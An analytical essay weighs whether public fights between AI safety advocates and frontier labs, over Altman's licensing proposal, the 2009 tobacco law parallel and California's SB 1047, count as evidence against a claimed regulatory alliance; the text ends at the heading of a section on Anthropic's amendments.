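# Open conflict between AI safety advocates and frontier AI labs as evidence against an alliance

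## What is the alliance that critics say exists?

"Baptists and bootleggers" is an economist's name for a coalition between people who want a regulation on moral grounds and people who want it because it makes them money. Since 2023, opponents of AI regulation in the United States have used the phrase to describe an alliance between AI safety campaigners and the largest AI companies. They say the campaigners, who fear severe harm from advanced AI, supply the moral case for strict rules, and the companies back strict rules because the rules would keep smaller rivals out of the market. If these critics are right, legislators have a reason to distrust a safety bill even when its sponsors are sincere.

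### Yandle's model

The phrase comes from Bruce Yandle, an American economist who in 1983 was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for competition and consumer protection. Yandle writes in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that he had long assumed costly regulations were mistakes, which economists could correct by teaching regulators about supply and demand. He changed his mind after 1976, when he took a government job reviewing other agencies' proposed rules. He found that many regulators knew economics quite well and that the regulated industries did not always oppose the rules. Some even feared he would get the rules removed. Yandle concluded that firms and workers often want regulation, because a carefully designed rule can protect them from competition and new technology while the public believes it serves only the common good.

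His example was the Sunday closing law, which shut bars and liquor stores for one day a week. Baptists lobbied hard for such laws because they thought it wrong to sell alcohol on a Sunday. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported the same laws because the closures removed all their legal competitors for the day. Regulators also liked the laws because a flat ban is easy to administer.

The Baptists make the public argument, while the bootleggers, less visibly, put some of their expected profits into politics. When Yandle restated the theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he argued that neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone. He added that the Baptists also watch over the law's enforcement once it has passed, which spares the bootleggers the trouble. The arrangement suits politicians well, because they can vote for a Sunday ban in the name of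 morality and still accept the bootleggers' money. The economist Russ Roberts, quoted by Econlib, pictures a politician with one hand raised to heaven and the other collecting the contributions.

The two groups' interests differ in the details. Bootleggers want less competition, not less drinking, so they would never support a ban on Sunday consumption, though Baptists might. Yandle therefore looked at the details of a rule to find its bootleggers. His best case was the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers, devices that clean the exhaust gas, even if it burned cleaner coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did interests tied to high-sulphur coal in the eastern states. Miners of cleaner western coal did not benefit, because the rule gave plants no credit for burning it.

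An alliance in this sense requires only that both groups want the same rule. They may plan together, but they don't have to, and they need not like each other or even meet. According to the description of one of Yandle's lectures, also titled *Bootleggers and Baptists*, members of either group would probably say that they despise the other. Hostility between AI companies and their critics therefore doesn't by itself refute the claim that they are allied.

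Yandle wrote in 1999 that once people know the theory, bootleggers and Baptists seem to be everywhere, which is a reason for caution in using the model as evidence. Almost every regulation helps somebody's business, so finding a company that would profit from an AI law proves little. The critic also has to show that the company wanted the law and worked for it.

### The labs, the advocates and the investors

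The alleged bootleggers are the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was founded in 2015. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) described its unusual structure at the time, in which a nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit business and a legal cap limited what investors and employees could earn. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which has been friendlier to regulation than its rivals and has spent money on politics to support it. The labs compete fiercely, and treating them as a single interest is already a simplification.

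The alleged Baptists are AI safety advocates, people and groups who campaign for measures against severe harm from advanced AI. They include the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, and Encode, which began as a youth movement. Their concerns range from the misuse of AI in building weapons to human extinction, and their demands range from disclosure to a halt in development. Some advocates used to work at the labs they now criticise.

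Venture capital firms are a third party to the dispute, often overlooked when people write only about "the industry". These firms buy stakes in young companies and profit if those companies grow. The most vocal is Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). It invests in many AI start-ups, which would bear the cost of new rules without a large lab's legal staff. Investors and labs are not entirely separate. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate A.I.*, pointed out that the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on the board of Meta.

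### Altman's call for licences

A Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 led more people to accept the charge of an alliance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared before a Judiciary subcommittee, where Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". According to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman said he would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to take the licence away. He would also set safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape into the wild, and require independent audits. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether tools like OpenAI's should need a licence, Altman replied that the company had been calling for that. He told Senator Mazie Hirono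 that he had much more powerful future systems in mind, and that the models available at the time did not need a licensing agency.

The Decoder's *An unlikely alliance* reports that one senator could not remember when companies had last pleaded for regulation. The alliance in the title was between Altman and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the industry, who sat at the same table and both supported a new agency. Marcus also told the senators that the big companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us". Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed about the agency because she thought existing regulators could do the work, and she wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Later that month Altman and other AI executives signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside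 pandemics and nuclear war.

Baptists and possible bootleggers had signed the same text. The licensing proposal looked like the other half of the pattern, because a licence is a direct barrier to entry. Altman's version had a threshold that would have exempted most small developers, but a newcomer trying to reach the frontier would have needed permission under standards that the existing labs had probably helped to write. Altman rejected the inference. *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* (Guzman, 2023) reports that he said he too opposed regulatory capture, and he told Kennedy that he held no equity in OpenAI. His statement about equity bears on his own motives more than on the company's, since its investors and employees did stand to profit.

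### Andreessen's version

Three weeks after the hearing, on 6 June 2023, Andreessen (2023) applied the model to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*. Most of the essay argues that AI will bring enormous benefits and that the fear of it is a moral panic. His historical example was Prohibition in the 1920s rather than Sunday closing laws, but he assigned the roles much as Yandle had. In his account, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI poses an existential risk. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI vendors, protected from competition by start-ups and by open-source AI, which anyone may use and modify.

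Andreessen then blurred the distinction between Baptists and bootleggers. He wrote that some apparent Baptists are really bootleggers because universities, think tanks, activist groups or media outlets pay them to attack AI. This is the weakest part of the argument. Anyone who campaigns for a living is paid by someone, so this test would make every professional advocate a bootlegger, and it doesn't show whether the advocates and the labs want the same rules. Andreessen would also be a bootlegger by this test. Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, observed that Andreessen gets paid more the more AI succeeds.

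Andreessen predicted that the bootleggers would win, citing banking as a precedent. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers demanded laws to break up banks that were "too big to fail", and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. In his telling, the big banks co-opted the law and came out much larger. He expected AI regulation to go the same way, leaving the sincere reformers wondering what had gone wrong. In a podcast interview the following month, which Confino reported in Fortune, he said that big companies "want a government-protected cartel", with so many lawyers and compliance checklists that nobody else could afford to be in the business. He did not say which companies, and a spokesperson for Andreessen Horowitz declined to give Fortune any examples.

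Andreessen objected only to the regulation he believed the labs were seeking. His plan would let the big AI companies build as fast and aggressively as they can, as long as the government doesn't protect them from competitors, and would put no regulatory barriers on open-source AI.

Andreessen's version also differs from Yandle's in what the Baptists gain. In Yandle's story, they get the Sunday bar closings they asked for, so they have no reason to turn on their partners. In Andreessen's, they are dupes who get nothing, which gives them every reason to turn on their partners once they notice. If safety advocates are in that second position, a public break with the labs could mean that an alliance had existed and failed.

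### Yandle on AI

Yandle took up the subject himself in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, an article that follows events up to February 2024. He saw Altman's warning about the dangers of AI as a "Baptist" appeal that might be altruistic ("who can know?"), but thought it also marked Altman as a potential bootlegger, because a company that helps set the standards for everyone else gains a first-mover advantage. Yandle thought other potential bootleggers had responded to this appeal. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had compared an AI licence to a driving licence, and Google had recommended regulation across many agencies and countries.

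He was most troubled by the form AI regulation was taking. Older regulators held hearings, issued a rule and left firms to compete within it. For AI, he saw an ongoing series of meetings among companies, citizen groups, scientists and officials, where rivals could learn what the others were developing while government looked on. Bootleggers and Baptists, he wrote, now "sit together in the open". He thought the likely result was cartel-like behaviour and fewer new products.

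The article hardly mentions safety organisations. The companies make the moral appeal themselves, much as Yandle's 1999 account of the climate negotiations described bootleggers turning up in Baptist costumes. A lab can therefore act as a bootlegger without help from the advocates, so evidence that a lab once sought favourable rules does not show that the advocates were its partners.

### What counts as capture

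Both Andreessen and his opponents describe the danger as regulatory capture. The most careful treatment of the term for AI, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy* (2024) by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, a bad law that industry didn't influence is not capture, and neither is a good law that industry lobbied for. So a lab and an advocacy group could support the same bill, and the lab could profit from it, without capture.

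Andreessen's charge matches an older, narrower idea of capture that the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, in which established firms support strict rules, such as licensing, to block new entrants. Wei and colleagues also count it as capture when companies lobby to weaken or prevent rules. In early 2024 they interviewed 17 AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. A majority feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none, the reverse of what Andreessen predicted. Most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured at that point. The sample is small and leaves out the companies' own view, so it is better evidence of what informed outsiders worried about than of what the labs were doing. Wei and colleagues also doubted the sincerity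 of some corporate accusations of capture, and cited Andreessen among their examples, though an accuser with money at stake may still be right.

The labs' public position has changed since then. In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate, where he and other executives urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach, according to Tech Policy Press. He still spoke of "sensible regulation" but did not want it to slow the companies down (Fortune, 2025). By then the labs were already openly in conflict with safety advocates. Several labs had opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risks that prominent safety groups supported. The two sides went on to fight over OpenAI's corporate structure, over later state laws and in election campaigns. If the labs and the advocates are allies, why have they fought so openly since 2024?

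## When does open conflict count against an alliance?

Critics who accuse labs and safety advocates of being allies could be making at least three different claims, and a public fight that would disprove one may not count against another.

The strongest claim is that advocates and labs have a coordinated alliance, in which they plan together to win the same rules. A weaker claim is parallel support, in which both back the same rule for different reasons without planning together, as Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers could. The narrowest claim is a partial alliance, in which advocates side with one or a few companies while the rest of the industry opposes them.

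Critics often move from claiming parallel support to claiming a partnership. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, writes that it would be unfair to accuse sincere safety advocates of directly seeking to capture regulators. It argues that the outcome can still be the same as if industry had lobbied for the law, which is a claim of parallel support. But its conclusion describes profit-seeking companies that "partner with" the advocates to raise rivals' costs, which is a stronger charge and needs stronger evidence.

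### Smith and Yandle's four strategies

Yandle drew similar distinctions himself in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 2014 book on the theory written with Adam Smith, an economist at Johnson & Wales University. According to Brian Sloboda's review, Smith and Yandle list four strategies. In the covert strategy, a bootlegger lobbies in a Baptist's language, as when an industry seeking import restrictions says they would protect consumers from poor foreign goods. In the cooperative strategy, the two groups openly join forces, as large retailers, insurers, unions and health campaigners did to back the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law. In the coordinated strategy, a third party, usually a political leader, assembles the coalition. President Clinton did this when he brought the housing industry and home-ownership activists together to press for different lending standards.

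Summaries of the book disagree about the remaining strategy, which Smith and Yandle call non-cooperative. Sloboda describes a partial alliance, in which one faction of a group sides with the other group. For example, firms with a new technology might join the Baptists against firms that still use the old one. The John Locke Foundation's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the Growth of Social Regulation* (2015) describes parallel support, in which the two groups pursue the same goal separately. Yandle has certainly applied the theory to parallel support. *Bootleggers, Baptists, and E-Cigarettes* (Yandle, Meiners and colleagues, 2015) applies it to groups "not necessarily working together". Some health advocates wanted limits on e-cigarettes, and so did businesses that profited from the existing tobacco market.

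A coordinated alliance between labs and safety advocates would be an example of the cooperative strategy, or of the coordinated strategy if a politician had arranged it. In the foundation's summary of the cooperative strategy, bootleggers support Baptist groups, so a lab giving money to campaigners would be one sign of it. The covert strategy doesn't require real Baptists, so even a fight between a lab and every safety group in the country would not be evidence that the lab wasn't using it.

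### What each claim predicts

The claims lead to different expectations about how labs and advocates will behave.

| Claim | Lobbying on a safety bill | Lawsuits | Election spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated alliance | Most labs and the advocates back the same text | Rare, and over side issues | Labs and advocates support the same candidates |
| Parallel support | Both back the bill but may argue over details | Possible on any other subject | No clear prediction |
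| Partial alliance | One or a few labs join the advocates and the others oppose them | Mostly against the opposing labs | The allied lab and the advocates support candidates whom other labs' money opposes |
| No alliance | Labs oppose rules that would cost them much | Wherever interests collide | Labs oppose the advocates' candidates or stay out |

A serious fight over one bill counts against a coordinated alliance as a whole, because such an alliance is supposed to last. Parallel support is judged one rule at a time, so if most labs oppose a bill that the advocates support, there was no industry-wide parallel support for that bill, but the two groups might still agree on the next one.

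An action is also stronger evidence against an alliance if it would be expensive or risky to fake. A letter opposing a bill takes little effort, so a company could send one for show. Spending millions of dollars to defeat the legislator who wrote the bill makes a lasting enemy and would be a strange thing to do to a partner. A lawsuit is also expensive, and it can force both sides to hand over private messages that secret allies would want to keep hidden. But lawsuits are often about something other than regulation, and two parties can fight bitterly in court and still want the same law.

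### The inference from conflict

Scott Alexander, a blogger who supported SB 1047, made the best-known version of the argument that open conflict is evidence against an alliance, after California's governor vetoed the bill. Many opponents had called the bill a Trojan horse for regulatory capture by the big AI companies. Alexander enjoyed watching three of the biggest, OpenAI, Meta and Google, "come out against it and prove them exactly wrong". He complained that he knew of no opponent who had admitted the mistake.

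Some socialists had dismissed the advocates as stooges of the technology companies and their talk of danger as a sneaky form of advertising. Alexander also thought the fight had "proven that AI doomers are willing to stand up to Big Tech", and that the left might now treat them as allies of convenience. The advocates' refusal to drop the bill is evidence of their independence, but a company could want capture even if the advocates were entirely independent of it. The evidence of what the companies wanted is their own opposition to the bill.

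The argument is a good answer to the Trojan horse theory, because companies that had designed the bill to protect themselves would have had no reason to ask the governor to veto it. But Alexander also reported that Elon Musk's xAI supported the bill and that Anthropic came round to it after changes, so his argument doesn't answer a critic who thinks only xAI or only Anthropic was the bootlegger.

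In *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) explained why a company that wanted regulation might still oppose SB 1047. He gave some credence to the capture theory, accepting that a licensing system could favour established companies. But SB 1047 relied on legal liability for enforcement, and "no firm wants to be exposed to more liability". A licence costs a large lab relatively little, whereas liability makes a developer pay when its model contributes to a disaster, and the labs with the most capable and widely used models have the most to lose.

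Lovely's "no firm" is probably too strong. A rich company can survive a judgment that would bankrupt a start-up, so in some markets liability might also reduce competition. His distinction between liability and licensing also weakens the argument from conflict. Labs that dislike liability would oppose a liability bill even if they would welcome the licensing agency that Altman had proposed to the Senate. Their opposition therefore shows that they didn't want this form of regulation, but not whether they wanted another.

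### How an ally might still oppose a bill

A company can fight a bill to get it changed rather than to block it. Anthropic's first formal position on SB 1047 was "support if amended", and Lovely reported that the company appeared to have obtained most of the changes it asked for. Someone who looked only at its early objections would have counted it as an opponent. A company that is bargaining should drop its opposition once it gets the main changes, so one that still lobbies for a veto probably never wanted the bill.

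Public positions can also mislead in the other direction. Wei and colleagues noted that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Trade associations make this easier, because a company can endorse rules under its own name while an association it helps fund lobbies against them.

Some scholars object to the assumption that a company opposing regulation isn't pursuing regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues define capture to include weakening or blocking rules. Only three of their interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One thought developers had no interest in using regulation to keep out competitors because their products weren't yet commercially successful, a reason that would no longer apply once they were. The other thought legal barriers hardly mattered when a single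 training run could cost a billion dollars.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) also counts efforts to undermine and resist rules. It sorts corporate tactics into 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and political donations to retaliation against whistleblowers, and finds 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that these figures don't measure how common capture is. They drew 25 of the articles from a collection already chosen for its bearing on regulation and capture. The two annotators assigned to each article picked identical mechanisms in only 21 cases before discussing their disagreements. The count also covers a very broad range of conduct, including breaches of copyright and privacy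 law.

A lab that defeats a good safety bill may have captured the legislature, but that doesn't support the critics who allege an alliance. They claim that the companies and the advocates push for the same strict rules. If the companies instead use their influence to kill the advocates' proposals, the advocates lose, and the more successful the capture, the less it looks like a partnership. Such a defeat could still fit Yandle's general theory, since a bill backed by Baptists but few bootleggers should struggle.

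Companies in the same industry can also want different things. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, a former congressional staffer, suggested that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law so that competitors bear the same costs. Another interviewee said that companies sometimes support regulation when it would embarrass a rival whose conduct is unpopular. Both motives would divide the industry. For example, a lab that already runs expensive safety tests has a reason to make them compulsory, while labs that don't run them have a reason to resist. Their opposition is very weak evidence about the first lab's motives.

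Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, offered a simpler explanation in 2024: the labs behave like other profit-seeking companies. Training a frontier model takes enormous sums, mainly from large technology companies and investors who expect a return and can take their money elsewhere. Leicht argued that even a lab founded for safety must therefore act as if it were maximising profit. Such a company may endorse regulation in principle, but it will fight costly rules. When a rule looks unavoidable, the company will try to make it as light as possible, or shape it to suit its own technical strengths or hold back smaller competitors.

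On this view, each lab follows its own interest bill by bill, so an alliance isn't needed to explain either support or opposition. The explanation is attractive because it doesn't assume a secret understanding between groups that are publicly at odds. Its weakness is that it can fit almost any position after the fact, by treating the bills a lab opposed as expensive and the bills it supported as cheap or useful. Testing it requires estimating what a bill's provisions would cost the labs before looking at the positions they took. Leicht would find it hard to explain a lab campaigning for a rule that clearly hurt its profits when no harsher rule was in prospect.

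### An illustration with numbers

How much a fight should change someone's mind depends on how likely the fight would be if the alliance existed, compared with if it didn't. The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of a coordinated alliance, and then learns that most labs oppose a safety bill. Suppose also that most labs would oppose such a bill 5% of the time if there were a coordinated alliance, and 60% of the time if there were no alliance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a new probability of

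(0.50 × 0.05) ÷ (0.50 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.60) ≈ 0.08.

Belief in the coordinated alliance falls from 50% to about 8%. Now take someone who starts with a 50% belief in a partial alliance. That claim already says that most of the industry is hostile, so let the chance of opposition be 50% instead of 5%:

(0.50 × 0.50) ÷ (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.60) ≈ 0.45.

The conflict was twelve times as likely without an alliance as with a coordinated one, but only 1.2 times as likely as with a partial one. It therefore lowers belief in a partial alliance only from 50% to about 45%. Better evidence of a partial alliance would be whether the supposed ally supported the bill, what it demanded in return and whether the bill would have hurt its rivals more than itself.

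A critic might object that allied labs would often oppose a bill for show, or to get better terms. If that raised the chance of opposition under a coordinated alliance from 5% to 30%, belief in the alliance would fall to about 33% in the same calculation, instead of 8%. The objection therefore weakens the evidence against an alliance, but only if the critic accepts that the alliance often looks from outside like no alliance. The claim then becomes harder to refute and also harder to support, because the labs' public behaviour is no longer strong evidence either way.

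The same calculation can't be repeated for every later fight, because fights between the same people over similar bills are not independent. Two episodes of opposition, each twelve times as likely without a coordinated alliance, would cut a 50% belief to about 0.7% only if, once we know whether there is an alliance, the outcome of one fight doesn't help predict the other. But the lobbyist who opposed liability last year will probably oppose it this year, and a single personal feud can produce a lawsuit, a hostile press campaign and a political donation.

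Suppose that, after one fight, a second has a 90% chance if there is no alliance and an 80% chance even if there is one, because the cause of the first remains. The second fight then lowers the probability of an alliance from about 8% to about 7%, not to 0.7%. A later fight is stronger evidence when it involves different companies, a different kind of rule or a different kind of action. If a lab that once opposed a bill over liability also opposes one that has no liability in it, liability becomes a less convincing explanation for the lab's opposition.

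### Tobacco regulation in 2009

US tobacco regulation is a real test case because campaigners and a cigarette company supported the same law while they remained enemies. On 12 June 2009 Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco products. In that day's debate, a supporter of the bill said over 1,000 health and faith-based groups backed it, including the American Heart Association, the American Lung Association and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (Congressional Record, 2009). Philip Morris, which had about half the US cigarette market, also strongly supported the bill's framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009).

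The other major cigarette companies opposed the bill. They accepted FDA regulation in principle, but feared that tight limits on marketing would help Philip Morris consolidate its dominance, because it is hard to take customers from the leading brand without advertising. In Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, a spokesman for R.J. Reynolds called it the most anti-competitive bill that Congress had passed in decades. A lawyer for Philip Morris's parent company said that supporting the bill would strengthen the firm's reputation as the most responsible manufacturer.

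Philip Morris fought the FDA's earlier attempt to regulate cigarettes all the way to the Supreme Court, and began to support FDA regulation only in 2000. According to Barker's *Thank You for Regulating* (2009), when a draft bill of 2000 left out protection against damages in state lawsuits, the company's chief lobbyist told congressional staff that it would do everything in its power to kill any bill of that kind. Barker also reports that the company publicly criticised two early bills while privately rallying support for them, so that it would not seem to be dictating terms to Congress. Its opposition was therefore sometimes a bargaining threat and sometimes staged. The dispute over damages fits Lovely's point that companies which accept regulation may still fight liability.

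The campaigners also kept opposing Philip Morris even though both supported the same kind of law. Talks over the legislation broke down in 2003, and Philip Morris blamed a late demand that the FDA have the power to ban cigarettes. In *Tobacco Bill Negotiations Failed Due to Loopholes Sought by Tobacco Industry*, Matthew Myers (2003), the president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, called this account completely false and said the company knew it was. Two years later Myers (2005) gave written testimony in the federal government's case against Philip Morris. In *U.S. Supreme Court Ruling Allowing Light Cigarette Lawsuits Is Victory for Consumers*, Myers (2008) welcomed a decision that let smokers sue the company for deceptive marketing. In May 2009, three weeks before the tobacco law passed, an appeals court upheld a ruling that Philip Morris and other companies had violated federal racketeering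 law.

Most of the industry opposed the bill, and a leading campaigner helped the case against Philip Morris, its one big supporter. This open conflict was good reason to reject the idea that the whole industry and the health groups were secretly working together, but it would have been wrong to conclude that no company sided with the campaigners for profit. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, called the law a compromise between tobacco control organisations and Philip Morris. They argued that even a perfect law would have benefited the company, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo and Philip Morris was the market leader. The alliance was partial, but it was closer than parallel support because the parties had negotiated over the legislation for years.

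The company's motives went beyond keeping out competitors. *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005), which draws on internal company documents made public through a legal settlement, found that Philip Morris hoped regulation would repair its image and improve its position in litigation. Its bad reputation was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing for FDA regulation* alleges that a 1996 company planning exercise concluded that Philip Morris should divide public health advocates, and that its pursuit of regulation was doing so. PR Watch is a campaigning source, but the health movement did split. Glantz and colleagues, who were tobacco control advocates themselves, thought their allies had conceded too much, including non-voting seats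 for industry representatives on the FDA's scientific advisory committee. If PR Watch is right, the company was cooperating with some of its opponents to fight the movement.

One case can show that such an alliance is possible, but not how often one occurs. Tobacco also differs from AI. Philip Morris already led its market by a wide margin, so a law that slowed change suited it especially well. A lab still trying to overtake its rivals would gain less from a law that preserved market positions, though it might gain from one that imposed its own safety practices on them. Much of what we know about Philip Morris's motives also comes from private papers that the company was forced to release. Without such papers from an AI lab, the best evidence of its motives is which provisions it fought for and against, and who would have paid for them.

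## Who opposed California's SB 1047, and why?

SB 1047 was a bill to impose binding safety rules on large AI companies, and AI safety advocates helped to write it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Its sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit. In California, sponsoring organisations help to draft a bill and campaign for it. Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, credits the three with much of the bill's detail, based on accounts from anonymous supporters. Economic Security Project Action contributed CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster where researchers could train AI models without needing venture capital.

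### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion), if that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. Another company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further) took on a developer's duties only if it spent more than $10 million on the computing. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

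The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them
- other harms of comparable gravity.

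Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to completely shut down every copy it controlled, though not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for dangers and respond to them. It had to publish the protocol, without trade secrets and sensitive details, and show the full version to the state's Attorney General on request. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

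Under SB 1047, companies could not stop employees or contractors from telling the state about violations or serious dangers, or punish them for doing so. Legislators strengthened these whistleblower protections in June 2024, shortly after current and former employees of OpenAI and Google publicly asked for such protection, according to CalMatters, a California news organisation.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop any violation. If a violation caused death, injury or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also sue for damages, which after a catastrophe could be far larger than the penalties. Developers could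 not use contracts to pass this liability to their customers.

The bill did not include the licensing scheme that Altman had proposed to the Senate, so a newcomer with enough money could have trained a frontier model without asking the state's permission. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers in the world, and their colleagues pointed out the lack of licensing when they endorsed the bill in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). But one feature might have favoured established labs. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared the developer's protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models, so the leading labs' practices would have influenced the standard for everyone else.

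### The August amendments

The state Senate passed an earlier version of the bill 32–1 in May. On 15 August the Assembly's Appropriations Committee approved the bill with changes that would make it "more palatable to Silicon Valley", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

The earlier version required tests good enough to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. The amended version required "reasonable care", the standard in negligence law, meaning the care a sensible person would have taken in the same position. Wiener also removed the Frontier Model Division, a planned state regulator that would have reviewed developers' certifications and issued guidance. The final bill still created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, inside an existing agency, to approve regulations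 such as changes to the computing thresholds.

The third main change limited the state's power to fine a company for breaking the bill's safety rules when nobody had been harmed. After the amendments, a developer that never published a protocol could face a court order, but no fine for that failure unless it resulted in harm or an imminent threat. Wiener also dropped the criminal penalty for perjury. That penalty was for lying to the state about a model's design or testing, but the start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders had claimed it could send developers to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software.

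The changes satisfied some critics but not others. *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* reports that Samuel Hammond, a think-tank fellow who had opposed the bill, now found it "very reasonable". Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the changes appeased "a couple of leading AI companies" while doing little for universities and open-source developers. If Wald was right, some labs had more influence over the text than the smaller players did, but they used it to weaken the bill, which is not the kind of influence Andreessen described.

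### OpenAI's letter and the reply from two former employees

OpenAI opposed the bill on 21 August, after Wiener had made these concessions. In the company's letter (OpenAI, 2024), chief strategy officer Jason Kwon argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because of its importance to national security and competition with other countries. He warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He accepted that states could make rules on narrower subjects, such as biased hiring and deepfakes.

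Wiener replied, not quite accurately, that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill. Kwon wrote that federal agencies were best placed to manage the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He objected to state enforcement of safety protocols on those risks, naming the Attorney General's office and the Board of Frontier Models. But his complaint was only about who would enforce the rules. He did not mention audits, shutdown, whistleblowers or liability, and he asked for no changes to the wording, whereas a company bargaining for better terms would normally say what it wanted.

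Kwon's silence on liability also means that Lovely's explanation for the labs' opposition is unconfirmed in OpenAI's case. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told CalMatters that liability was "alien to tech" and was what worried the companies. This is plausible, but Gandhi is a campaigner guessing at his opponents' motives.

OpenAI's preference for federal rules could fit the capture theory, since Altman had asked Congress, not California, for a licensing agency. But Kwon's letter listed the federal measures that OpenAI supported, and none would have created a licensing system. They were President Biden's executive order on AI, two bills on research access and education, and a bill to give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, which develops guidance and tests. If the company still wanted a protective licensing system, the letter was a natural place to ask for one.

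Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) answered Kwon's arguments the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. William Saunders had worked on OpenAI's technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo on its policy staff. Both had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely, and they were "disappointed but not surprised" by its lobbying against the bill.

They made five main points about OpenAI's position:

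- The federal measures that OpenAI cited did nothing to protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe.
- Waiting for Congress made no sense, because its leaders had said they would not pass meaningful AI regulation. If Congress did act later, its law could override California's.
- OpenAI and other developers had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. The main difference was that the companies would now have to show the public that they were keeping those promises.
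- Fears that developers would leave California were contrived. OpenAI had said the same about the European Union's AI Act and had stayed. Moving would not help anyway, since the bill applied to any company doing business in the state.
- Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but opposed it once "actual regulation is on the table".

The second and fourth points seriously weaken Kwon's case. The final bill did not apply where federal law preempted it, so California could have acted first without blocking a national system. And a company that moved its headquarters to Texas could have avoided the bill only by giving up its Californian customers.

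The third point is less convincing. Breaking a voluntary commitment carries no penalty, and the bill added yearly audits, fines and possible damages. OpenAI could sincerely support the commitments and still think the law would cost too much. Saunders and Kokotajlo said OpenAI's complaints did not seem to be in good faith, but they could not show what its executives privately believed.

They also compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Anthropic had raised specific concerns, asked for changes and then concluded that the amended bill was probably beneficial, whereas OpenAI had chosen to "fearmonger and offer excuses". They praised how Anthropic had engaged with the bill but disagreed with some of the changes it had requested.

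### How Anthropic changed the bill

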